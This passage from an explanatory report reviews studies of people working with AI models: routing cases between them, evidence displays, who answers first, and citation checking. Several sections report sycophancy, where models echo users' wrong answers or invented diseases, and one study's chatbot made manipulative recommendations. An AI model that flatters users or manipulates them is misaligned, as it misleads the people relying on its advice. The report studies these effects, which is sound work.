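The people in that first test worked without the model's help. The model was right only 60.5% of the time on these sentences, so showing people its output could make their judgments worse. Jain and colleagues tested this by comparing ten conditions, one without assistance and nine with it, using a different group of about 72 people for each. One version showed only the model's search results, and another added the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Six more showed its reasoning, verdict or confidence in various combinations. The ninth showed a debate, with one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

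Only the search results with selected evidence clearly helped, raising individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% without assistance to 73.3%. None of the other six forms of assistance reliably changed accuracy, which was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate.

The averages combine two opposite effects. When the model was right about a sentence, people scored 71.3% unaided and 86% when they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the model was wrong, the same display made people significantly less accurate. Their overall score of 69.8% implies that accuracy on these sentences fell from about 61% to roughly 45%. Showing only the search results and evidence, without the model's verdict, raised accuracy to 79.3% when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided).

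Paying for accuracy didn't remove overreliance on the model. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided people did somewhat better on the sentences the model got wrong, but people who saw the model's reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate on them than unaided people.

The best score in the study came from combining routing with the evidence display. In a larger follow-up, the majority verdict of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences:

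Gain = 14.6% × (84.5% − 60.5%) = 3.5 points

That gives a combined score of about 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice rather than the evidence, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Individual accuracy with the evidence was 75.1%, while practised people with no assistance scored 74.1% on the same sentences in a later round.

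By that later round, practice had changed how the displays affected people. Routing still worked, with a combined score of 90.3% when people worked unaided. Adding the evidence display gave 90.5%, which was no longer a detectable difference. The fullest display, with the reasoning, verdict and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An office that tests a display on new staff may therefore need to test it again after a few months.

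### Eight tasks on which routing gained little

Shi and colleagues repeated the attempt with newer models and a much wider range of tasks, using data from July and August 2026. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight sets. Topics included cultural facts, puzzles, whether an AI system was being deceptive, and whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

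People scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. The person was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either has it, would have scored 78.0%. Choosing between a person and either model had a higher possible score than choosing between the two models. On the test questions, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a perfect chooser between one of the models and the people.

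Actual routing achieved very little of this potential gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence score, rescaling method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they kept whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the people alone and the model alone.

That average gives weak confidence scores and small tasks the same weight as the rest. The researchers also pooled the test questions and used a comparison between the agreement among Sonnet's five answers and the agreement among the three people to route them. Routing scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet. Some gain is therefore possible, but 0.9 percentage points is a small fraction of the gain that was available.

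Part of the problem was that the models were often consistently wrong. On unsafe robot instructions, for example, people were right in 39 cases where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A rule based on disagreement among the model's answers can't detect these cases.

Low confidence also didn't reliably mean that people would do better. When Sonnet's answers to a cultural question were split, people were right and Sonnet wrong 33 times, and the reverse happened 17 times. When its answers to a puzzle were split, only the people were right 11 times, and only Sonnet was right 17 times. A single threshold fitted to all the tasks has to treat low confidence the same way on both. For Gemini, the fitted threshold sent only 54 of 3,163 questions to people, which yielded 15 of the 418 possible corrections.

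Calibration had the same weakness. After the researchers rescaled the scores on the pooled questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 percentage points overall, but it remained 14 to 18 points within individual tasks. Scores that are too high on one task and too low on another can look well calibrated on average. The office could miss the same problem in its expense claims if, say, the model were overconfident about foreign receipts and underconfident about train tickets.

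Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by their content. A language model assigned each question to a person or a model, following written rules about what each does well. The rules came from an earlier study of different tasks. This routing scored about a point below the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

They also tested two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. The catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%, against 62.5% unaided). In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. The catch rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose.

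Offering alternatives did little to make people look past the model's top answer. On one of the deception tasks, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The smaller questions left people with little to do. Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions for the cultural questions.

Shi and colleagues don't treat these comparisons as causal, because they recruited people for each condition separately and can't show that the assignment was random. The catch rate fell by about 15 points under both methods, which is hard to ignore, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

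If the effect is real, routing makes it more harmful. Assistance mainly helps on questions the model gets right, and a router already gives most of those to the model. The harm occurs on questions the model gets wrong, which people are there to correct. When Shi and colleagues applied routing to individual answers, the gains from assistance largely disappeared, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the combined answer was still 7.2 points less accurate with the three suggestions than without them.

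### Why the two studies differ

The simplest explanation is that fact-checking suited routing unusually well. Jain and colleagues' model was extremely accurate when its confidence was high, and people beat it by almost 11 points when its confidence was low. Routing helps only when both conditions hold, and Shi and colleagues' tasks often lacked one or the other.

The methods also differed. Jain and colleagues chose one threshold for one task on the same sentences they scored. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on separate questions from several tasks, then applied them to all eight, including two that had supplied no training questions. They had three human answers per question, while Jain and colleagues had about 5.5, and a majority vote is usually more accurate with more people. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

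Results on factual questions that people can look up offer some support for the first explanation. On Shi and colleagues' questions of this kind, routing between Sonnet and unaided people gained up to 5.0 points over Sonnet, that pairing's largest gain on any of their tasks. Gemini was already at 89.2%, and routing added at most 0.4 points. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions from the same source with GPT-5-mini between November 2025 and February 2026. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%.

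Across all of Xu and colleagues' tasks, though, the best routing rule scored 69.3% and the model alone scored 68.9%, and their study was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's best confidence score had an AUROC of about 0.81 on a mixed set of questions, but on three sets about deceptive AI assistants, every score they tried was close to 0.50, which is no better than chance. People's errors on those three sets were also among the least similar to the model's, so routing failed where a person's judgement might have been especially useful. An office that handles several kinds of case should therefore set and test a threshold for each, and may find that for some kinds no threshold helps.

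### Dividing a single case

A single case can also be split between the model and a person. Processing an expense claim might involve reading the receipt, converting the currency and deciding whether a dinner had a business purpose. The model could do the first two and leave the third to an employee.

Xu and colleagues tested this on questions for which GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. The model split each question into smaller ones, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions for which that confidence was below 80%, and could correct the model's answers to the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it split each original question into 8.86 smaller ones, and 20% of the smaller questions went to people.

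| Type of question | Test questions | People alone | Model alone | Divided between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Deceptive assistants (three sets) | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All, including types not listed | 122 | 35.2% | 37.7% | 29.5% |

The results on factual questions are encouraging because the combination beat both people and the model alone, and people answered nearly half of the smaller questions. Factual questions are easy to divide because each person or date they ask about can be looked up separately. The gain on reading passages is much weaker evidence about shared work, since only 0.5% of the smaller questions there went to people and the final score was the same as the model's.

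The complete failure on deception happened because the model divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never produced a question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked the question that mattered. The percentages are very rough because there were so few test questions, but a fall to zero correct out of 17 is unlikely to be chance. Anyone who divides work this way should check that the pieces still cover the original task.

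For comparison, Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the whole question. Individual accuracy on the same 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's accuracy alone. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance.

### When people decide for themselves

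In everyday use, people often decide for themselves when to let the model act, without a fitted threshold. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied such decisions in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players formed nine teams, each with two agents as teammates in every game.

In one part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned ten points. Interrupting with a wrong answer lost the team five points and shut the whole team out of the question. A team that had lost confidence in an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the agent immediately.

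Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, and that these eight got 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. The ninth, a strong team, muted its agents too readily. The teams had much more trouble deciding when to mute. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. The other 18% came early, by almost ten questions on average. These figures are estimates because nobody knows who would have answered if an agent had stayed silent.

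The teams based their decisions mostly on an agent's recent accuracy, but they also muted agents more on topics where the agents were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting an agent for a whole game is a crude form of routing, and Gor and colleagues recommend controls that let people switch a model off for particular topics.

In the other part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. An agent picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. Choosing perfectly among the team's first answer and the two agents' answers would have been right 81.2% of the time. The teams did slightly better than that because discussion sometimes led them to a right answer that neither they nor the agents had given at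 first.

Confidence scores were again a poor guide. When teams used them to decide whether to change their answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Agreement with an agent could also mislead a team. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. But the players' success rate at choosing between agents that disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

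Office staff probably won't learn as quickly as the tournament's players. The question writers deliberately chose questions on which people and models had different weaknesses, and the players found out within moments whether an agent was right. An employee who lets a model approve expense claims may not hear about a mistake until the next audit.

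## Choosing who answers first

When an employee and a model both work on the same expense claim, the office has to decide who goes first. If the model goes first, the employee reads its answer before forming their own. If the employee goes first, they write down an answer, then see the model's and may revise their own. The office can also have both answer without seeing each other's work, and then have someone compare the two answers.

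With an image classifier, the second and third orders are nearly the same, because the program receives only the image. A language model uses whatever is in the conversation, so if the employee pastes in a verdict along with the claim, that verdict can change the model's answer.

The person and the model can therefore influence each other. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. An employee who reads "refuse, this was a private dinner" may then notice mainly the signs of one. The matching weakness in models is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. Everett and colleagues link it to training in which people rate a model's outputs, since people may give higher ratings to outputs that agree with them.

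People who agree with a model may be anchored by its answer, or, as Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, they may simply defer to the model unless they see a clear reason not to. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, but they need different remedies. Hiding the model's answer until the employee has written down their own should prevent anchoring, but it does little about deference, because an employee who thinks the model is more likely to be right can still switch to its answer afterwards.

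### Two orders tested on physicians

Everett and colleagues tested 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, comparing having the physician answer first with having the model answer first. They customised GPT-4 with written instructions rather than further training. They used the same six written cases and one-hour limit as the first trial by Goh and colleagues.

In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the model and read its analysis before answering. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians answered with conventional resources such as reference sites and Google, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, then show a table of all the diagnoses, with who had proposed each one and a short critique. Viewing this comparison was optional for the model-first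 group.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both orders beat conventional resources, by 6.8 points with the physician first (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points with the model first (4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference between the orders could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

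The 75% is the physician-first group's score on its first answers, so part of that group's gain may come from reviewing the cases a second time. The baseline seems sound, since physicians without GPT-4 scored a median of 74% on the same cases in the earlier trial.

The paper gives three scores for the model alone: a mean of 87%, a median of 89.5%, and an unexplained 90% in the abstract, which is probably the median rounded up. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the right comparison, and neither order's mean exceeded it. The 87% comes from only 30 model answers, five for each case. It may be slightly low, because the graders counted only the first three of the model's seven suggested next steps, although nobody had asked the model to rank them.

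The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a physician would act on. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (1.1 to 16). The two groups did about equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory, so this difference needs confirming.

In the physician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the model's advice and fell in 8%. Eleven of the 12 drops were by one point out of four.

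### When the model has seen the person's answer

The model's second opinion in the physician-first group was not independent, although it was meant to be. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of the model's analyses from each group with physicians' first answers to the same cases. When the model had received the physician's answers, its list contained all three of that physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In the model-first group, where it had received no answers, its list contained all three of another physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. The corresponding figures for next steps were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but such a large gap in diagnoses is very unlikely to be due to chance.

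The model listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated the physician's three, it had room for only two others. Everett and colleagues didn't measure whether this made the list less accurate, but a physician who had missed the right diagnosis was probably less likely to find it in the list.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied what happens to the user's mistakes. They gave 60 people with little chatbot experience imaginary survival scenarios. In each, participants ranked items by importance, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and gave a final ranking. The researchers compared the top six items with an expert ranking, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the highest places.

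People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had left out. For roughly every four such items in a user's ranking, the model's recommendations contained one more of them. The final score was about 0.09 lower if the model repeated all of a user's wrong items than if it repeated none.

Training the users helped only a little. Koyuturk and colleagues taught 32 of them to leave their own assumptions out of their requests and to ask the model for criticism and evidence. The other 28 got general tips on writing clear requests. The first group's training didn't measurably reduce the number of wrong items the model repeated or improve the final rankings, but it did make the model much less likely to put a wrong item exactly where the user had.

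The experiment never tested GPT-4o without showing it the user's ranking, so some of the shared mistakes may be coincidence. Both might independently have thought a mirror was useless in the desert, for example. Tests on simulated patients provide the missing comparison. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, published in June 2026, gave six models 1,273 exam cases. Holding a conversation changed each model's accuracy by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient held a biased belief. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small model, began with the right diagnosis. When the patient then mentioned "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up, the model put it at the top of its list.

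Stronger models may be less easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites a study in which larger models resisted such suggestions better, although reasoning models sometimes found justifications for the user's false belief. An office can test its own model by adapting the design of *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. It would give the model each case twice, once with a neutral request and once with a wrong answer suggested, and count how often the model switches from the right answer to the suggested one.

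People can easily mistake this kind of drift for confirmation. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own judgement. But a model's agreement may be very weak evidence that the person is right. In an experiment on charitable donations, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that 87% of model advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of human advisers.

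### The case for making people answer first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think for themselves, usually by requiring them to answer before they see the model's answer. The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds to see them.

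| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of these errors that people caught, though they still caught far fewer than they did with no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because people also used good advice less. The averages imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%.

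The forcing column combines all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for interrupting people in general, but weaker evidence for making them answer first in particular. People also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which could be a problem for an office that wants staff to keep using the tool.

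*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI was an image classifier. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it slightly less often (89% against 91%). For the findings with the most reliable reference answers, answering first raised radiologists' accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy hardly differed, at 90% with the radiologist first and 91% with the AI first. The AI alone scored 94%.

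Answering first didn't take noticeably longer, but it made the AI's advice almost irrelevant. The radiologists changed only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. Suppose the office's employee, who scores 70 alone while the model scores 80, were equally stubborn. The employee would accept one of the model's 20 useful corrections and keep 9.5 of the 10 answers that only the employee had right:

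Final score = 60 + 1 + 9.5 = 70.5

The office would be paying for a model that adds half a point. The problem was milder in the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, but physicians who answered first still left more than half of GPT-5's useful corrections unused.

### What happened when the AI got worse

The best argument for having the person answer first is that it might protect against a model that gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what appeared to be a heart-sound classifier, not a language model.

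The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they answered. The others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

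Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there shows how often people caught the error. It was 65% for people who saw the recommendation first and 52% for people who answered first, about the same as guessing. Individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people, so the 13-point gap could be due to chance and doesn't establish that answering first does harm. The trial also gives no sign that answering first protects people from wrong recommendations.

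The participants who answered first could still do the task. Their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than their final answers. Participants had often given the right answer first and then changed it. In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. This mismatch can't fully explain the fall in the accuracy of final answers, because participants gave their unaided answers to the same mismatched recordings.

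Only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether studies count the answers people give before or after seeing the AI's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge from witness statements how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In one of the three cases, a fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment. People who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment were right 66% of the time, while people who judged it afterwards were right 37% of the time. The gap narrowed once the first group had also seen the wrong assessment. Only 43% of them then gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of people who saw the AI's assessment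 first, and that difference could be due to chance.

A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had the same result. When the AI's wrong assessment was on the screen, 31% of those who had judged first got all three of the affected cases right, compared with 30% of the others. Judging first led to better first answers, but most of the benefit had disappeared by the final decision, which is the one that matters to the office.

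This can't be the whole explanation, because Buçinca and colleagues measured final answers and still found a benefit. Their task may have made the AI's mistakes easier to see. The simulated AI made mistakes by overlooking an ingredient on the plate, so participants could find the error by looking at the picture again. A participant who doubted a heart-sound recommendation could only replay the recording. But the witness statements in Agudo and colleagues' second experiment also pointed clearly to one verdict, and people were still swayed, so making an error easy to see isn't always enough to stop people from following it.

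Deference explains more of the pattern. In Schlicker and colleagues' trial, people lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although their answers were no worse than before. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, and many seem to have blamed themselves. The radiologists, by contrast, stuck to their answers. Their experience, a median of nine years in the job, may not be the reason, because experience made no difference among Schlicker and colleagues' participants. The stated accuracy may have mattered more, but neither study varied it.

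Other experiments suggest that forcing does not reliably help. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues tested whether members of the public predicted re-arrests differently if they recorded a provisional answer first, and found no anchoring effect. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence.

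Their own experiment tested a different kind of forcing on 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes made manipulative recommendations. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of these. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't reliably different from either figure, so the extra effort had no clear benefit over the warning alone.

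### Matching the order to the work

Letting the model go first makes sense when it is clearly more accurate than the employee and someone else regularly checks that this is still true. In those conditions, having the employee answer independently first mostly gives them something to defend, and it takes extra time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model-first group was about a minute faster per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant. But when the model goes first, the office never learns what the employee would have said alone, so it can't measure how much good advice the employee adopts or how much bad advice they resist.

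Letting the person answer first is better when the person is at least as accurate as the model, or when the model may get worse without warning. It works only if people are willing to keep an answer that differs from the model's. An office can encourage this by telling staff how accurate the model has been on the office's own recent claims, instead of quoting the supplier's test results. It should also track how often employees change their answers after seeing the model's. Those who almost never do are getting little use from the model. If they almost always do, they might as well have seen its answer first.

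Answering separately and then comparing takes the most work, because the employee has to check every claim in full, but it makes agreement useful evidence. In the office example, the employee and the model agree on 70 claims and are right on 60 of them, or 86%, compared with 80% for all the model's answers. Agreement is useful in this way only if the model hasn't seen the employee's verdict, and Everett and colleagues' trial showed that instructing the model to ignore the verdict isn't enough. It is safer to give the model only the claim and the receipts, save its answer, and then introduce the employee's answer in a new conversation.

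The other 30 claims still need a decision. If the employee makes it, they may defer to the model again, as seems to have happened with the heart sounds. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving disagreements to a third party, such as an auditor or a committee. This is worth doing when disagreements are rare or mistakes are costly. Where neither is true, an office could let the model go first on most claims and have the employee judge a random sample separately, which would at least show whether the model was getting worse.

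## Giving the reviewer the means to check the model's answer

Separate judgements save the employee no time, so most offices let the employee read the model's answer and check it. How well this works depends on how much time and effort the check takes. An office can reduce both by showing information such as the model's reasoning or the relevant line of the expenses policy alongside the answer.

Such material helps only if it looks different when the model is wrong. In the office example, the model is right on 80 claims out of 100. Suppose it explains every answer, and the employee finds the explanation convincing on 72 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Of those 90 answers, 72 are right, which is still 80%, so the explanations haven't helped the employee tell right answers from wrong ones, though they have probably made the employee more confident. Now suppose the model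 quotes the policy instead, and the employee finds the quotation convincing on 72 of the right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones. Of those 76 answers, about 95% are right, and the employee can concentrate on the other 24, of which 16 are wrong.

### Six things to show

Say the model recommends refusing a restaurant bill because it was for a private dinner. The office could show the employee any of the following.

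| Display | How it could help | How it could merely persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The bare answer | An unexpected refusal makes the employee look again | There is nothing to check, so the employee must trust it or redo the work |
| An explanation | It names a fact to check, such as the dinner being on a Sunday | The model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer too |
| Stated confidence | It directs attention to doubtful claims | A high figure discourages checking, even when the model is confidently wrong |
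| A citation | It takes the employee straight to the rule or the receipt | The passage may be genuine and relevant without settling the question |
| Highlighted passages | The employee has less to read | The employee may skip whatever the model failed to highlight |
| A second model's critique | It points to a possible mistake | It may invent a fault, or miss a real one and so reassure the employee |

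An answer alone can be very persuasive. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers in France and Italy in which people could answer a question or say they didn't know. With AI advice, the share who said they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The experiment shows how readily people follow wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how advice usually affects accuracy.

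Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. It also cites evidence that a language model's explanation isn't necessarily the reasoning that produced its answer, so an employee who finds no flaw in the explanation may not have checked that reasoning. Explanations seem to work better when they give people evidence to verify. This fits the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which search results and quotations helped people but the model's reasoning and verdict did not.

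In another fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. Showing confidence scores, even good ones, may therefore reduce checking without helping people use the advice better.

Some evidence supports highlighting. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI-written summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. To check a summary, the reader has to go back to the text it was meant to replace, whereas a highlight already shows the original words. Highlighting images may work less well. Chanda and colleagues cite research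 in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced a classifier, made radiologists quicker to defer to both right and wrong diagnoses.

### Citations to court filings

When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, in which the court decides without hearing from the defendant. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found defects that should have prevented judgment altogether in 4% of the cases, awards that should have been smaller in 10%, and errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment in 32%.

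The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that runs on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The assistant breaks each case into seven legal requirements, and each requirement into smaller questions. For the time limit on suing, the questions are whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the creditor filed within four years of it. A case that fails any of the smaller questions fails the requirement.

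For each question, the software finds the most relevant pages in the case file, which averages 55 pages. The model then picks out the quotations and tables it needs. A separate program looks for each of these in the filings and discards any that it can't find. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open any citation to see the passage on the original page.

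This order of steps guards against invented quotations, but it doesn't ensure that the model quoted the right passages. Citations are also less useful when the answer is "not satisfied", because no quotation can show that, for example, a date is missing from the file. The reviewer still has to search for it.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. All the students had 80 minutes of training, the same files and the same list of requirements. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

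On average, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant than without it, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. Averaging the published scores for the seven requirements gives roughly 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. The pair's higher average suggests complementarity, and the pair beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not find this advantage statistically significant.

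The assistant helped the students most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the last payment and the time limit. The assistant helped less when finding the passage was the easy part. One requirement involved tracing who had owned the debt since the lender wrote it off, which takes more reasoning, and the improvement there could be due to chance.

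Average accuracy was again misleading on the question of whether the creditor had asked for more than the complaint allowed. It rose only from 90% to 91% with the assistant, but students who had the assistant caught this defect 17 times out of 18, compared with 11 out of 18 for students without it. They also rejected slightly more valid requests, which cancelled out most of the gain in the average. For a debtor who would have had to pay too much, the extra catches matter much more than the extra rejections.

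Worledge and colleagues looked for overreliance by examining cases where the assistant's recommendation was wrong. Students who saw these recommendations still answered correctly most of the time. However, students without the assistant tended to do slightly better on the same items, so some of those who saw a wrong recommendation had probably followed it. The pattern appeared across requirements, but it affected only a few cases in each, and the gains from correct recommendations were larger. Because nobody answered before seeing the recommendation, the comparison is between different students and can't show who changed their mind.

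The students without the assistant set a fairly high standard, because they had more than twice the time that court staff have and a checklist that the court's procedure doesn't include. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases that the researchers sampled from requests for judgment, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The assistant might therefore help more in the court than in the trial. But experienced staff may need it less, and people may check it less carefully after months of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

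### Citations to medical texts

Chanda and colleagues examined more closely how citations affect a reviewer's judgement. Their tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives the ten best passages to a language model, which answers the question and lists the passages it used. In the study, which began no earlier than June 2026, 46 physicians saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model with public weights.

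Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, and rated whether each cited text contained enough information to support CORA's answer. They could then change their own answer. The relevant sentences were already highlighted, and the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a source's reputation wouldn't affect the ratings.

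Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no separate group without CORA, so part of the gain may come from the physicians taking a second look at the question.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of these before they saw its advice and in 31 afterwards, so the catch rate calculated from the published counts fell from 52% to 34%. CORA's accuracy was 87.5%, higher than the physicians achieved with its help.

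What the physicians thought of the citations went along with large differences in how they used the advice:

| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Of the 23 errors that physicians introduced, 15 occurred when they saw support for a wrong answer and gave up their own right answer.

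The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. By the same published counts, CORA was right about 92% of the time when the physicians thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 73% when they didn't. But they also saw support in 50% of the decisions in which CORA was wrong, compared with about 81% of those in which it was right.

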